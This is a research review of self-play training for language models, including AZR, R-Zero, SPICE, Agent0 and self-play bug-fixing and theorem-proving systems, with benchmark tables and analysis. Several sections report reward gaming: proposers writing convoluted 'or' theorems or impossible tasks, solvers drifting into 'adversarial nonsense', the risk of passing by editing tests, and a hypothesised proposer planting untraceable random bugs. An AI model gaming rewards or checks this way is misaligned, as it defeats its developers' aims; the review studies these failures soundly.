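Uninformative rewards also affect models other than Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training with coin-toss rewards as a way to find out what a model can already do but usually doesn't. In one experiment, the questions were strings of random tokens. Training on them affected an OLMo 2 model very differently depending on whether a mathematics instruction came before the tokens, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A prompt that asks for careful reasoning can apparently bring out useful behavior, which training then makes more common, even if the rewards don't depend on whether the answers are correct.

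#### Did Qwen memorize the test questions?

Wu and colleagues tested for memorized problems by showing each model the first 60% of a test question and checking whether it could write the rest word for word. A model that has never seen the question will almost always fail. The table shows their results next to AZR-Coder-7B's gains.

| Benchmark | Completed exactly by Qwen2.5-7B | Completed exactly by Llama-3.1-8B | AZR-Coder-7B's gain |
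|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 33.7% | 0% | +17.5 |
| MATH500 | 21.2% | 3.8% | +18.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 0% | +13.3 |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% | +19.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | +6.7 |

Qwen2.5-7B's training data clearly included many of the AMC and MATH500 questions. Wu and colleagues didn't test the coder model, but it comes from the same family and was probably trained on much of the same material. Their AMC set also had 83 questions instead of 40.

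AZR's largest gain is on Minerva, which Qwen2.5-7B had apparently not memorized, since it could complete only one of the 272 questions. AZR raised the general model's Minerva score from 25.0 to 38.2, which is 36 more correct answers and more than three standard errors. If AZR mainly helped the model recall answers, the gains should be largest on the benchmarks it had memorized, so this is probably the best single piece of evidence that the gains aren't just memory. However, the completion test would miss problems the model may have seen in different words. The finished Instruct model also scores 35.7 on Minerva, so a good part of the improvement may have been within easy reach of the base model.

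AIME 2025 is a stricter test because the competition took place in February 2025, after Alibaba had released Qwen2.5 in September 2024. The general model went from one correct answer out of 30 to four, which proves little by itself. The combined results for all six models the researchers trained are clearer, with 4 of 180 answers correct before training and 20 after. On AIME 2024, the combined total rose from 7 to 22.

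The models therefore gained about as much on the new questions as on the old ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained on curated mathematics problems often improved on AIME 2024 but much less on AIME 2025, which they took as a sign of overfitting. AZR may be less prone to this because it never trains on anything that resembles a competition problem. Still, all of the increase on AIME 2025 came from the four Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and 6 of the 16 extra correct answers came from the large coder model with the suspicious starting score.

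Correct rewards also matter when the questions are new to the model. Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps, which no model could have memorized. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions of a given length and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and when they rewarded the worse answers, performance collapsed. AZR's rewards come from running the code, so they count as correct rewards.

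Benchmarks can also fail to separate good methods from mediocre ones. *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, found that models trained on a benchmark's own training problems scored nearly as well as models trained directly on its test questions. When that happens, a method that teaches better reasoning has little room to score higher.

#### What the Llama result adds

Llama-3.1-8B should be a good test of whether AZR works outside the Qwen family. Its overall score rose by 3.2 points, or about 2.7 standard errors, so the gain is probably not due to chance. But almost half of it comes from LiveCodeBench, where the score went from 0.0 to 8.5. A model that solves 54% of the beginner problems in MBPP+ should solve at least a few of LiveCodeBench's roughly 880 contest problems, so the zero suggests that the grading program couldn't read its answers.

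Without LiveCodeBench's contribution, the overall gain would be about 1.8 points. Most of that comes from Minerva, where Llama went from 5.5 to 14.0, and from HumanEval+. The result supports a small benefit outside Qwen, but it is too weak to show that AZR would improve another model family as much as it improved Qwen.

### Did the model learn new skills or become more reliable?

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt has risen from 1% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model has a 92% chance of solving each one at least once, while the trained model will almost certainly solve only the first. The expected share of problems solved within 256 attempts has therefore fallen from 92% to 50%.

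Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used it to test whether RLVR teaches models anything new. Four of the paper's eight authors, including Andrew Zhao and Gao Huang, also worked on AZR, which came out a month later.

One study compared base and trained models from the Qwen and Llama families on problems in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. AZR was later compared with several of the same trained models, including SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero and CodeR1-12k. With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version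 with 128 attempts per problem.

The same pattern appeared during training. In one run, the success rate on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) kept falling. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. The base model already tended to write the trained model's solutions, as measured by the probability it assigned to them.

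A model with hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem could guess the answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound. The trained model also solved 25, with sound reasoning for 23. Guessing is even less of a concern in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests, and the results there were similar.

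They conclude that current RLVR makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and can narrow the range of problems they can solve. The choice of algorithm made little difference. All six they tried, including REINFORCE++, which AZR's method adapts, left the trained model's single-attempt score more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested.

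This limits what AZR's scores can show, but the gains are still useful. In most uses, nobody can check 256 answers and pick out the right one. A model that solves a problem 60% of the time is much more useful than one that solves it 1% of the time, and most people would say it reasons better. The finding matters more for the larger aim behind AZR, taking models beyond what people can teach them, because that requires a model to reach solutions it couldn't find before.

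#### Counterexamples

Later results don't all agree with Yue and colleagues. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared four trained models with their starting models and found no consistent loss with up to ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to settle the matter, since the base models in Yue and colleagues' study often needed far more to catch up. Hochlehnert and colleagues' result for DeepScaleR, a small model trained by reinforcement learning, also fits the earlier pattern. It led its starting model on AIME 2024 by 9.0 points with one attempt but by only 0.2 with ten.

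The random arithmetic problems give a clearer counterexample. After training on them with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher on average than the original model did with the best of 16 answers. Wu and colleagues suggest that it learned to combine single steps it could already do well. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not achieve this with the same training. The reward gave partial credit for answers close to the right number, so some of Qwen's improvement may have been in precision. Sixteen is also, again, a modest number of attempts.

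The choice of training problems may also matter. Liang and colleagues had a model write new versions of questions from an existing dataset, and Chae and colleagues report that its scores improved even at large k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues and credits a curriculum, meaning a planned progression of training problems. AZR also keeps producing new problems and adjusts their difficulty, so it might do better on this test than ordinary RLVR.

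#### The test on AZR itself

Chae and colleagues measured pass@k for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter coder models before and after AZR training, on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and AIME. As usual, the trained models were ahead with a few attempts and the base models were ahead with many, but the base models' lead was not statistically significant.

They suggest that AZR preserves the base model's range better than standard RLVR does, perhaps because its problems are more varied. That is possible, but a difference too small to detect in one experiment doesn't establish it, especially on test sets as small as AIME. The curves show no sign that AZR solves a wider range of problems than its base model.

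Chae and colleagues argue that AZR can't, even in principle, learn to solve problems that its base model has no chance of solving. Training only adjusts the probability of answers that the model writes. If the base model gives every correct answer to a problem a probability of zero, no correct answer will ever appear, and there will be nothing to reward. They build on the "invisible leash", a general argument about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and show that letting the model choose its own problems doesn't remove this limit.

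The strict version of this argument almost never applies, because a language model normally gives every possible token some probability, however small. Chae and colleagues therefore add a version for very unlikely answers, in which each update can multiply their total probability by no more than a certain factor. These increases compound, so a limit of 1.05 per update would still allow the probability to grow by a factor of about 39 billion after 500 updates.

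Their argument also assumes that practice on one question changes only the answers to that question, but a real model uses the same parameters for all questions. AZR's mathematics scores rose even though it never practiced on competition problems, so the argument doesn't fully describe its training. Practice on one kind of problem can change how a model handles another. Whether this ever lets a model solve problems it previously had no hope of solving can only be settled by measurement, and it doesn't seem to have done so in the two small models that Chae and colleagues tested.

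## Does improvement continue as the model keeps setting its own problems?

According to a caption in *Absolute Zero*, the loop of proposing and solving problems "can be repeated indefinitely". The researchers ran it for 500 steps, and their 3-billion-parameter model seemed to level off after about 200. Later groups trained similar systems for longer or in repeated rounds. Most of the improvement came early, then some models stalled and others got worse. One system kept improving for 200 rounds, but it worked toward a fixed set of theorems that its researchers had supplied.

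Pu and colleagues came closest to a longer run of AZR. They trained their 4-billion-parameter model on output prediction for up to 700 steps. With both the filter and Python's marking in place, the model improved quickly until about step 160, while the proposer was still supplying new problems. It then improved more slowly by practicing on stored problems until about step 440, and after that it stagnated. In a companion run, fewer than 1% of the problems proposed late in training were fit to train on. The researchers' explanation was that few new problems were still at a difficulty the solver could learn from.

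AZR stores every valid problem regardless of difficulty, so it wouldn't run short of problems in the same way. Instead, it would probably spend more and more of its practice on problems it could already solve.

### R-Zero improves for three rounds, then gets worse

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without the code executor as well. They start with two copies of the same base model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them, and train the two in turns. One round goes like this:

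1. The challenger trains for 5 steps while the solver stays fixed. The solver answers each new question ten times, and the challenger's reward depends on how many of the answers agree.
2. The challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the solver again answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, which is the answer that will count as correct.
3. The system keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the label.
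4. The solver trains on the remaining questions for 15 steps. It earns 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

Apart from a penalty for repetition, the challenger's reward in R-Zero is 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, where s is the share of answers that match the most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. Chae and colleagues tried the same formula in AZR, but with s as the share of correct answers.

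The table shows the average scores of three sizes of Qwen3 model on seven mathematics benchmarks, and the share of the largest model's labels that were correct.

| Stage | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | Correct labels, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.8 | 32.7 | 42.6 | |
| Round 1 | 27.4 | 39.2 | 48.1 | 71% |
| Round 2 | 27.2 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 56% |
| Round 3 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 49.1 | 49% |
| Round 4 | 25.2 | 38.3 | 46.5 | 42% |

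The 4-billion-parameter model gained 6.5 points, 5.5 of them in the first round, then lost 2.6 in the fourth. It still finished well above where it started. The smaller models peaked sooner. This pattern suggests that increasing model size delays the decline but doesn't prevent it, though the evidence covers only three sizes of one model family.

Google's Gemini judged the labels in this table. A separate check with OpenAI's GPT-4o gave higher accuracies of 79%, 69% and 63% over the first three rounds, but showed a similar decline. The questions also got harder. The solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly, but 47% of the third round's.

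Huang and colleagues also list scores for AZR's method on the same kind of base model. R-Zero scored higher, by 49.9 to 46.4 with 4 billion parameters and by 53.7 to 52.7 with 8 billion. (The paper gives R-Zero's best 4-billion-parameter average as 49.9 in one place and 49.1 in others.) These scores don't show that voting is better than running code, because R-Zero was trained on mathematics, which the benchmarks test, while AZR was trained on Python puzzles.

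### Wrong labels

Voting is a good way to find the right answer if the solver is usually right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard result that if each answer is independently correct with a probability above one half, the majority of a large enough set of answers is almost certain to be correct.

Majority voting can lower accuracy when the solver is right less than half the time. Suppose the solver makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong. If it is right 60% of the time, the majority of 11 answers is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 answers about 98%. If it is right 40% of the time, those figures fall to 25% and 2%. Voting does less harm when the mistakes vary, because the right answer can then win with well under half of the votes.

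R-Zero's reward pushes the challenger toward questions on which voting is unreliable. The reward is highest when the solver's answers are split, and the solver often gets such questions wrong. The questions from which the solver could learn the most therefore tend to have the worst labels. Discarding questions with very little agreement helps somewhat. When Huang and colleagues removed that filter, which also discards easy questions, the mathematics average fell from 49.1 to 47.4 and the average on general reasoning tests from 31.2 to 26.7. Even with the filter, label accuracy kept falling. Huang acknowledged to VentureBeat, a technology news site, that this is a fundamental problem for models that train themselves.

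Using one model for both roles made the labels worse. In that version, 63% of the labels were correct in the first round and 33% in the third. The score peaked at 47.3 after one round and fell to 43.9 by the fourth. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. AZR's answers come from Python, so overconfidence can't corrupt them.

In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) also used one model and a vote, among four answers. The proposer gets only a topic, such as algebra word problems. For programming, it writes five tests with each problem, and the solver's reward is the share of tests that its program passes. The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters and tested them on three-digit multiplication, linear equations and problems from the contest site Codeforces.

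| Version | Multiplication | Linear equations | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.1 | 44.0 | 32.0 |
| Reward for correct format only | 82.6 | 55.3 | |
| Proposer never updated | 93.4 | 56.3 | 34.3 |
| Full method | 94.8 | 60.0 | 39.1 |

Voting clearly helped with multiplication. On linear equations, about 70% of the gain came from learning the answer format. The table can't show whether improvement would have continued, because each figure is the best test score within 100 steps, averaged over three runs. A model that peaked at step 40 and then declined would look the same in the table as one that was still improving.

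One of the printed examples shows how a vote can reinforce a mistake. The proposer asks for 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which is about 235.69. The solver calculates 384 ÷ 104 as about 3.69, keeps only the 3, and answers 235. If most of its other attempts also drop the decimal part, 235 becomes the label, and training makes the mistake more common. Chen and colleagues warn that nothing inside such a system can correct an error the model makes consistently.

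Wrong labels may not fully explain R-Zero's decline. Huang and colleagues point out that the smallest model began to slip when 71% of its labels were correct, while the largest kept improving at 49%. They suspect a more general problem with training on self-written text, in which a model loses variety or amplifies its own biases. But label quality could explain more of the decline than they allow, because the smallest model's first slip was only about 0.2 points. The first drops of more than a point came in rounds when 51% of labels were correct for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 42% for the largest.

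### Repetitive problems

When one kind of question earns a high reward, the proposer has little incentive to produce other kinds until the solver masters it. R-Zero therefore compares the wording of the questions in a batch, groups similar ones, and subtracts from each question's reward a penalty equal to its group's share of the batch. If a quarter of the questions are in one group, each of them loses 0.25. Without this penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average was 45.8 instead of 49.1, so more than half of its gain disappeared.

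The penalty doesn't completely solve the problem. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that the proposer in R-Zero still stagnates early in training, at about the same time as the solver stops improving. One likely weakness is that the penalty compares only wording, so the proposer can avoid it by rephrasing the same idea.

Asking for variety doesn't seem to work well either. Chen and colleagues had their model write 6,400 arithmetic problems before training, 16 at a time, with instructions to cover a wide range of difficulty. These were less varied than problems written one at a time during training, and the solver learned less from them. Another remedy is to include past examples in the prompt, as AZR does, which helped in the original ablations.

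### Problems that are hard for the wrong reasons

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies how a proposer changes over a very long run when it is rewarded for problems that the solver rarely solves. The solver starts with 3,323 theorems to prove in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. For each theorem the solver hasn't yet proved, the proposer writes a related but simpler one as a stepping stone. The solver tries every theorem eight times per round. The proposer's reward for difficulty is much like AZR's.

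After about 4 million attempts, the proposer began to write long statements that joined several claims with "or". More than 80% of its theorems eventually had this form, compared with under 10% of the original theorems, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. Proving any one of the claims is enough to prove the whole statement, even if it looks hard. The solver had more of the proposer's theorems to train on than before, but it made no faster progress on the original ones.

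The remedy was a third role, the guide, which scores each new theorem on how relevant and how cleanly stated it is. The guide is a fixed copy of the starting model with a little extra training in the format. The proposer's reward is the difficulty reward multiplied by the guide's score. With the guide, the new theorems stayed about as short and simple as the originals.

The effect on results was smaller. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run to estimate what share of the theorems the solver would eventually prove. The estimates were 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. These estimates can vary by about 1.1 points, so the gap alone is weak evidence, but the guided version was also ahead throughout training.

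The guided run is the best evidence so far that such training can continue for a long time. The solver was still proving new theorems after 200 rounds. It proved nearly 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved, although it had twice as many attempts. The 7-billion-parameter solver also proved more theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family, but it had many hundreds of tries at each theorem, compared with four for the larger model.

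The version most like AZR gave its proposer a fixed prompt, showed it none of the unproved theorems and rewarded it only for difficulty. Its solver did no better than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the original theorems. The proposer wrote many hard problems, but they did not help the solver work up to the unproved theorems. The result applies only loosely to AZR, which shows its proposer past problems and aims at general skill instead of a particular list of theorems.

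Tasks can also become hard by becoming impossible. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues at Meta (2025) had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model write instructions and then follow them. A separate reward model, which estimates how good a response is, scored the answers, and the proposer got more reward when the scores were lower. After 500 rounds, the proposer wrote a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it wrote a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 meters on one 12-liter scuba tank. Unlike AZR, this system had no rule withholding reward for tasks that the solver always fails.

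Some of these runs degenerated into what the researchers call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when code was no help. In response, Kuba and colleagues had the original model rate each exchange on a seven-point scale for clarity and helpfulness, and added the rating to both roles' rewards. They write that training could then continue "effectively, indefinitely", but they report win rates only for the finished models.

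Those win rates are modest. On a set of test instructions, GPT-4o rated the trained model's answer above the original's 40.6% of the time. Against itself, the original would win about a third of the time, with the rest ties or losses. Training on instructions from an existing dataset gave a win rate of 40.9%. Starting from that second model, further training by self-play with the quality rating raised the win rate to 43.1%, while self-play without the rating lowered it to 40.0%.

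### When the supply runs out

Even a well-behaved proposer can write only the problems that its own knowledge allows. Bailey and colleagues tested this by freezing the proposer. The number of useful new theorems fell steadily as the solver learned to prove the kinds that the proposer tended to write. Training the proposer worked better than freezing it, even without the guide, so the proposer can learn to write problems that it would rarely have written before.

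Pu and colleagues tried to widen the supply of problems by relaxing the filter on programs. They trained a model normally for 150 steps, then began admitting 5% of the programs that failed the checks. By step 450, its accuracy on output prediction was 42%, compared with 67% for a model trained with the strict filter throughout. They suggest occasionally adding outside problems instead, but they didn't test this.

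The solver can cause a shortage too. Bailey and colleagues also tried training the solver with a method similar to GRPO. The solver's attempts soon became almost identical, so it proved a given theorem either every time or never. The proposer then received no reward and stopped learning. The final result was essentially the same as with no self-written theorems. They solved this by training the solver only on correct proofs of theorems that it proves at most half the time, which kept its attempts varied. AZR may face the same risk, since Chae and colleagues found that the variety in its models' word choices also fell during training.

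### Can a closed loop teach a model anything new?

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, asks how far a system could improve with no input from outside. Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, imagines an observer who judges the system's performance but can't influence it, and argues that improvement depends on three conditions:

- **Feedback.** The system needs an internal signal, such as a reward, that stays in line with what the observer wants. Reinforcement learning can correct behavior that earns a low reward, but it can't correct the reward itself.
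- **Coverage.** The system has to keep producing experience that is varied enough to include everything the observer cares about.
- **Scale.** It needs enough computing power and memory. Schaul treats this as a temporary obstacle and concentrates on the other two.

If all three hold, Schaul sees no fixed limit on improvement. One of the paper's examples is a system that writes and proves mathematical statements, checks the proofs in Lean, and saves useful intermediate results until it can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a then unproven conjecture about prime numbers.

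The failures in the experiments fit the first two conditions well. Wrong labels, convoluted theorems and impossible instructions are failures of feedback, and repetitive questions are a failure of coverage. AZR does well on feedback if the aim is to predict what Python will do. Its coverage is narrow, because it practices only three types of short puzzle and the observer presumably wants good reasoning in general.

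Schaul proposes having models play many "language games", which are exchanges with fixed rules and a score at the end. A reliable score is easier to write for a narrow game than for language as a whole, and a large collection of games could provide broad coverage. *Language Games as the Pathway to Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2025) takes up the idea and argues that such games would let a model go beyond a fixed body of knowledge.

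There is a simple objection to this. Without outside input, everything a model writes depends only on its parameters and on random numbers, and random numbers contain nothing about the world. Information theory expresses this as the data processing inequality. If W is some fact about the world, θ the model's parameters and T any text the model generates, then:

```
I(W; T) ≤ I(W; θ)
```

Here *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The model's text can't contain more information about *W* than its parameters already did, however long the model questions itself.

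The usual reply is that this measure ignores the work of extracting the information. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so formally the factors add no information, but anyone who needs them still has to calculate them. The rules of Go likewise determine the best move in every position, but AlphaGo Zero had to play many games to find good moves. Training on the results of such work can let a model quickly recall them or apply the methods that produced them.

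The Python interpreter does computation for the model and corrects its mistakes about Python's rules. A model that made no such mistakes could in principle work out every output itself, and running the code would only save time. But the interpreter can't supply facts about the world, such as the melting point of a new alloy or the result of an election. A loop like AZR's can therefore improve how a model reasons, especially about code and mathematics, but it can't teach the model new facts of this kind. *Dr. Zero* (2026) avoids this limit by connecting the loop to an external search tool.

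Formal results on these loops are still fairly limited. Huang and colleagues justify their 50% target with a lower bound on the distance between the current solver and the best possible one:

```
distance ≥ p(1 − p) / (2β²)
```

The distance is a standard measure of how much two models' answers differ, p is the solver's success rate on a question, and β is a constant that controls how varied its answers are. The bound is largest at p = 0.5, so a question that the solver gets right half the time guarantees the most room for improvement, though training may not achieve it. The bound also uses the solver's actual success rate, while R-Zero measures agreement among the solver's answers.

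Pu and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Ali Rad and colleagues about training with an unreliable checker. The proof uses a quantity called J, the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect checker has a J of 1, and one that guesses has a J of 0. On a fixed set of questions, training makes the model worse once J falls below zero, so a checker can make many mistakes and still be useful.

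A loop that writes its own questions may tolerate fewer mistakes. Pu and colleagues applied the same measure, J, to their program filter, which accepted every valid program and a chosen share of invalid ones. Accuracy on output prediction was still 65% when the filter accepted 20% of invalid programs, but fell to 0.4% when it accepted 40%, even though J was then 0.6, far above zero. They attribute the drop to errors building up, because bad problems also change what the proposer writes next. These results compare only loosely with the proof, because the runs rewarded the solver for agreeing with itself and did not separately check its answers.

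## Does the method work outside short Python puzzles?

Extending AZR to another subject requires a substitute for Python that can supply correct answers and check the solver's attempts as easily. Software tests and proof checkers nearly meet this requirement. Documents can supply answers, but a model has to match each answer to a question. For stories and summaries, researchers have had to rely on models to grade the results.

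### Bugs in real software

Many software projects come with tests, small programs that confirm that the main code behaves as it should. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, used these tests to train a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta. The model plants bugs in real projects and then repairs them:

1. As proposer, the model explores a project, works out how to run its tests, and writes a script that does so.
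2. It removes code or undoes an old change, so that some tests fail.
3. It deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug, and saves those edits separately.
4. The system runs the tests to confirm that the bug is real. It also restores each changed file on its own, and rejects the bug if restoring any one of them fixes no failing test.
5. As solver, the model gets the broken project and the missing test code, which shows what the repaired program has to do.
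6. The system puts back the original test files and runs them. The solver earns 1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.

Restoring the test files stops the solver from passing the tests by editing them. The researchers also delete the project's change history, where the solver could look up the original code. A failed repair can become a new bug for the solver to fix, which adds bugs that are more like programmers' own mistakes.

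After training, the model solved 52 more of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. That is a gain of 10.4 percentage points, about five times the reported standard error. On the 731 problems in the harder SWE-Bench Pro, it gained 7.8 points. These benchmarks describe each problem in ordinary language, while in training the model saw only test code, so the skill carried over to a different kind of request.

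Wei and colleagues also trained the same model on the same projects using issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The self-play version stayed ahead on both benchmarks throughout training. This is a better comparison than most in the original AZR experiments because both versions had the same starting model and settings. However, the self-play version also relied on human work, since every test file it used had to exist in the project already. Programmers had therefore mostly decided what counted as correct.

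The proposer's reward is adapted from AZR's. With s as the share of successful repairs:

```
reward = −1          if the bug fails the checks
reward = −0.8        if s = 0 or s = 1
reward = 1 − 1.8s    otherwise
```

With eight tries per bug, the average reward for a valid bug is highest when the solver's long-run success rate is about 26%, the same as in AZR. But the results were almost as good when the researchers gave 1 for any valid bug and −1 for any other. They suspect that the proposer can learn little about what makes a bug hard from one noisy number. Training the solver on a fixed collection of bugs from earlier runs worked less well than self-play. A fresh supply of problems therefore seems to matter more than rewarding a particular difficulty, which fits the small effect of proposer training in AZR.

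The instructions to the proposer mattered too. When the researchers simply asked for a bug, the model tended to make one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Asking it to remove large pieces of code worked better, and mixing in requests to undo old changes worked best.

This takes far more computing power than AZR. Each training run used 512 Nvidia H100 GPUs, 448 of them just to run the model on its tasks. A test run may take up to 90 seconds, while AZR limits a whole program to 10 seconds.

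Wei and colleagues describe two ways such a loop could fail. A capable enough proposer could plant a function that fails at random and then make the whole project too tangled for anyone to find it. The solver's success rate would stay at the proposer's ideal level indefinitely, and the solver would learn nothing. A less extreme danger, which they say also applies to AZR, is that the proposer adjusts difficulty in only one way, such as by adding digits to multiplication problems. They present both risks as theoretical, and recommend basing problems on a wide range of real projects and not training the proposer for too long.

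### Theorems with machine-checked proofs

A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, however strange the theorem. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a system that starts with only the axioms of a subject and a model with random parameters. It invents statements and tries to prove them, aiming for ones that are hard but provable. Rules built into the generator ensure that even an untrained model writes only well-formed statements. The system improved in propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. The name "Zero" would suit Minimo better than AZR, since Minimo's model had no prior training, but Minimo worked only in these three small domains.

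Later systems start from pretrained models and existing mathematics. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) generated 12,289 conjectures from 40 files of Lean's main mathematics library. Only 3,776 (31%) were well-formed and too hard for a standard automatic proof method. Even those could be false, and a false conjecture has no proof for the solver to learn from.

The theorem-proving system with a guide, which kept improving for 200 rounds, is the most thorough test in this area. Bailey and colleagues compared it with STP, an earlier self-play system for Lean. STP bases new theorems on ones it has already proved, while the guided system bases them on ones it hasn't. The guided system pulled ahead after about a million attempts. In the rounds before it first proved a target theorem, it was training on more of the related theorems it had written for that target. This would make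 sense if the related theorems helped it prove the target, but a solver that is improving for any reason would also prove more of them over time.

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) makes the idea of a stepping stone more precise. It links two theorems x and y if every prover f in some class has nearly the same chance of proving either one:

```
|success(x, f) − success(y, f)| ≤ ε
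```

The framework assumes that a program can efficiently list the neighbors of any theorem. In practice, Bailey and colleagues use a language model's judgment to find them, which is much less reliable.

Lean checks that a proof fits the formal statement, but not that the statement means what somebody intended. Bailey and colleagues began with 5,000 problems that software had translated into Lean, and used an OpenAI model to discard those that translation errors had made impossible to prove. This removed about a third, leaving 3,323. People's judgment also shaped the guide. The researchers looked at the theorems from a long trial run and instructed the guide to mark down the faults they saw.

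### Questions from documents

Python and Lean don't help with questions about biology or history. In *SPICE*, the proposer reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question with an answer taken from the text. The solver must answer without seeing the passage, so the proposer has information the solver lacks, even though both are the same model.

In one example, the passage gives the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon. Early in training, the proposer asks for the Moon's diameter. Later, it describes an alien planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse, and the solver has to use the ratio of their sizes to work out the distance to the star.

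The researchers trained four models and also ran AZR and R-Zero themselves. For another comparison, they used a fixed 32-billion-parameter model as the proposer. They averaged the scores over eleven benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning.

| Starting model | Before | R-Zero | AZR | Larger fixed proposer | *SPICE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
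| Qwen3, 8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker, 3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker, 8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

*SPICE* beat AZR by 2.2 to 4.2 points. In the same comparison, AZR improved the two OctoThinker models by 7.0 and 8.9 points. These gains are better evidence that AZR works outside the Qwen family than the original result with Llama.

The choice of documents strongly affected what the 4-billion-parameter model learned. Before training, it averaged about 40 in mathematics and about 28 in general reasoning. Training with only mathematical documents raised the mathematics average to 53.4 but the general reasoning average only to 29.8. Training with only general documents raised the two averages to 44.4 and 37.0.

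To test whether both roles were improving, the researchers paired later versions of each with an early version of the other. The early solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35% as the proposer's questions got harder. The solver's success rate on the early proposer's questions rose from 55% to 85%. Because one role is held fixed, these tests avoid the ambiguity of AZR's training rewards.

The answers in *SPICE* are less reliable than AZR's. It accepts any question in the right format, and nothing checks that the answer taken from the text answers the question. If the model misreads a passage when it writes a question, the solver would be rewarded for making the same mistake. Using documents makes such errors less likely but can't rule them out, whereas running a program can.

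### A calculator, but no answer key

*Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives its solver a Python tool and lets it alternate between reasoning and running short programs. A separate proposer, which starts as a copy of the same model, writes the problems. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver's answers to a problem differ and when the solver uses the tool, with up to four uses counted per problem.

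The system takes ten answers and treats the most common one as correct, as R-Zero does, rather than using Python to decide which is right. Python prevents arithmetic errors, but the most common answer can still be wrong if most attempts set up the problem wrongly. Xia and colleagues reduce the damage by giving less weight to problems on which the answers disagree.

| Version | Mathematics, 4B | Mathematics, 8B |
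|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| Before training, with the tool | 44.2 | 53.2 |
| AZR | 46.4 | 52.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| *Agent0* | 52.5 | 58.2 |

The abstract reports an 18% improvement for the larger model, from 49.2 to 58.2. But the untrained model scores 53.2 when it has the tool, so training accounts for only 5.0 of the 9.0 points. The score was still rising in the third round (55.1, 56.5, then 58.2), which is about when R-Zero's largest model peaked.

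The ablations are odd because they leave the larger model with a lower mathematics average than it had before any training. The average falls to 46.8 without proposer training and to 48.7 without the reward for using the tool. Either training on a poor set of problems harms the model or these runs aren't fully comparable with the others, so the ablations don't show clearly how much each part contributes.

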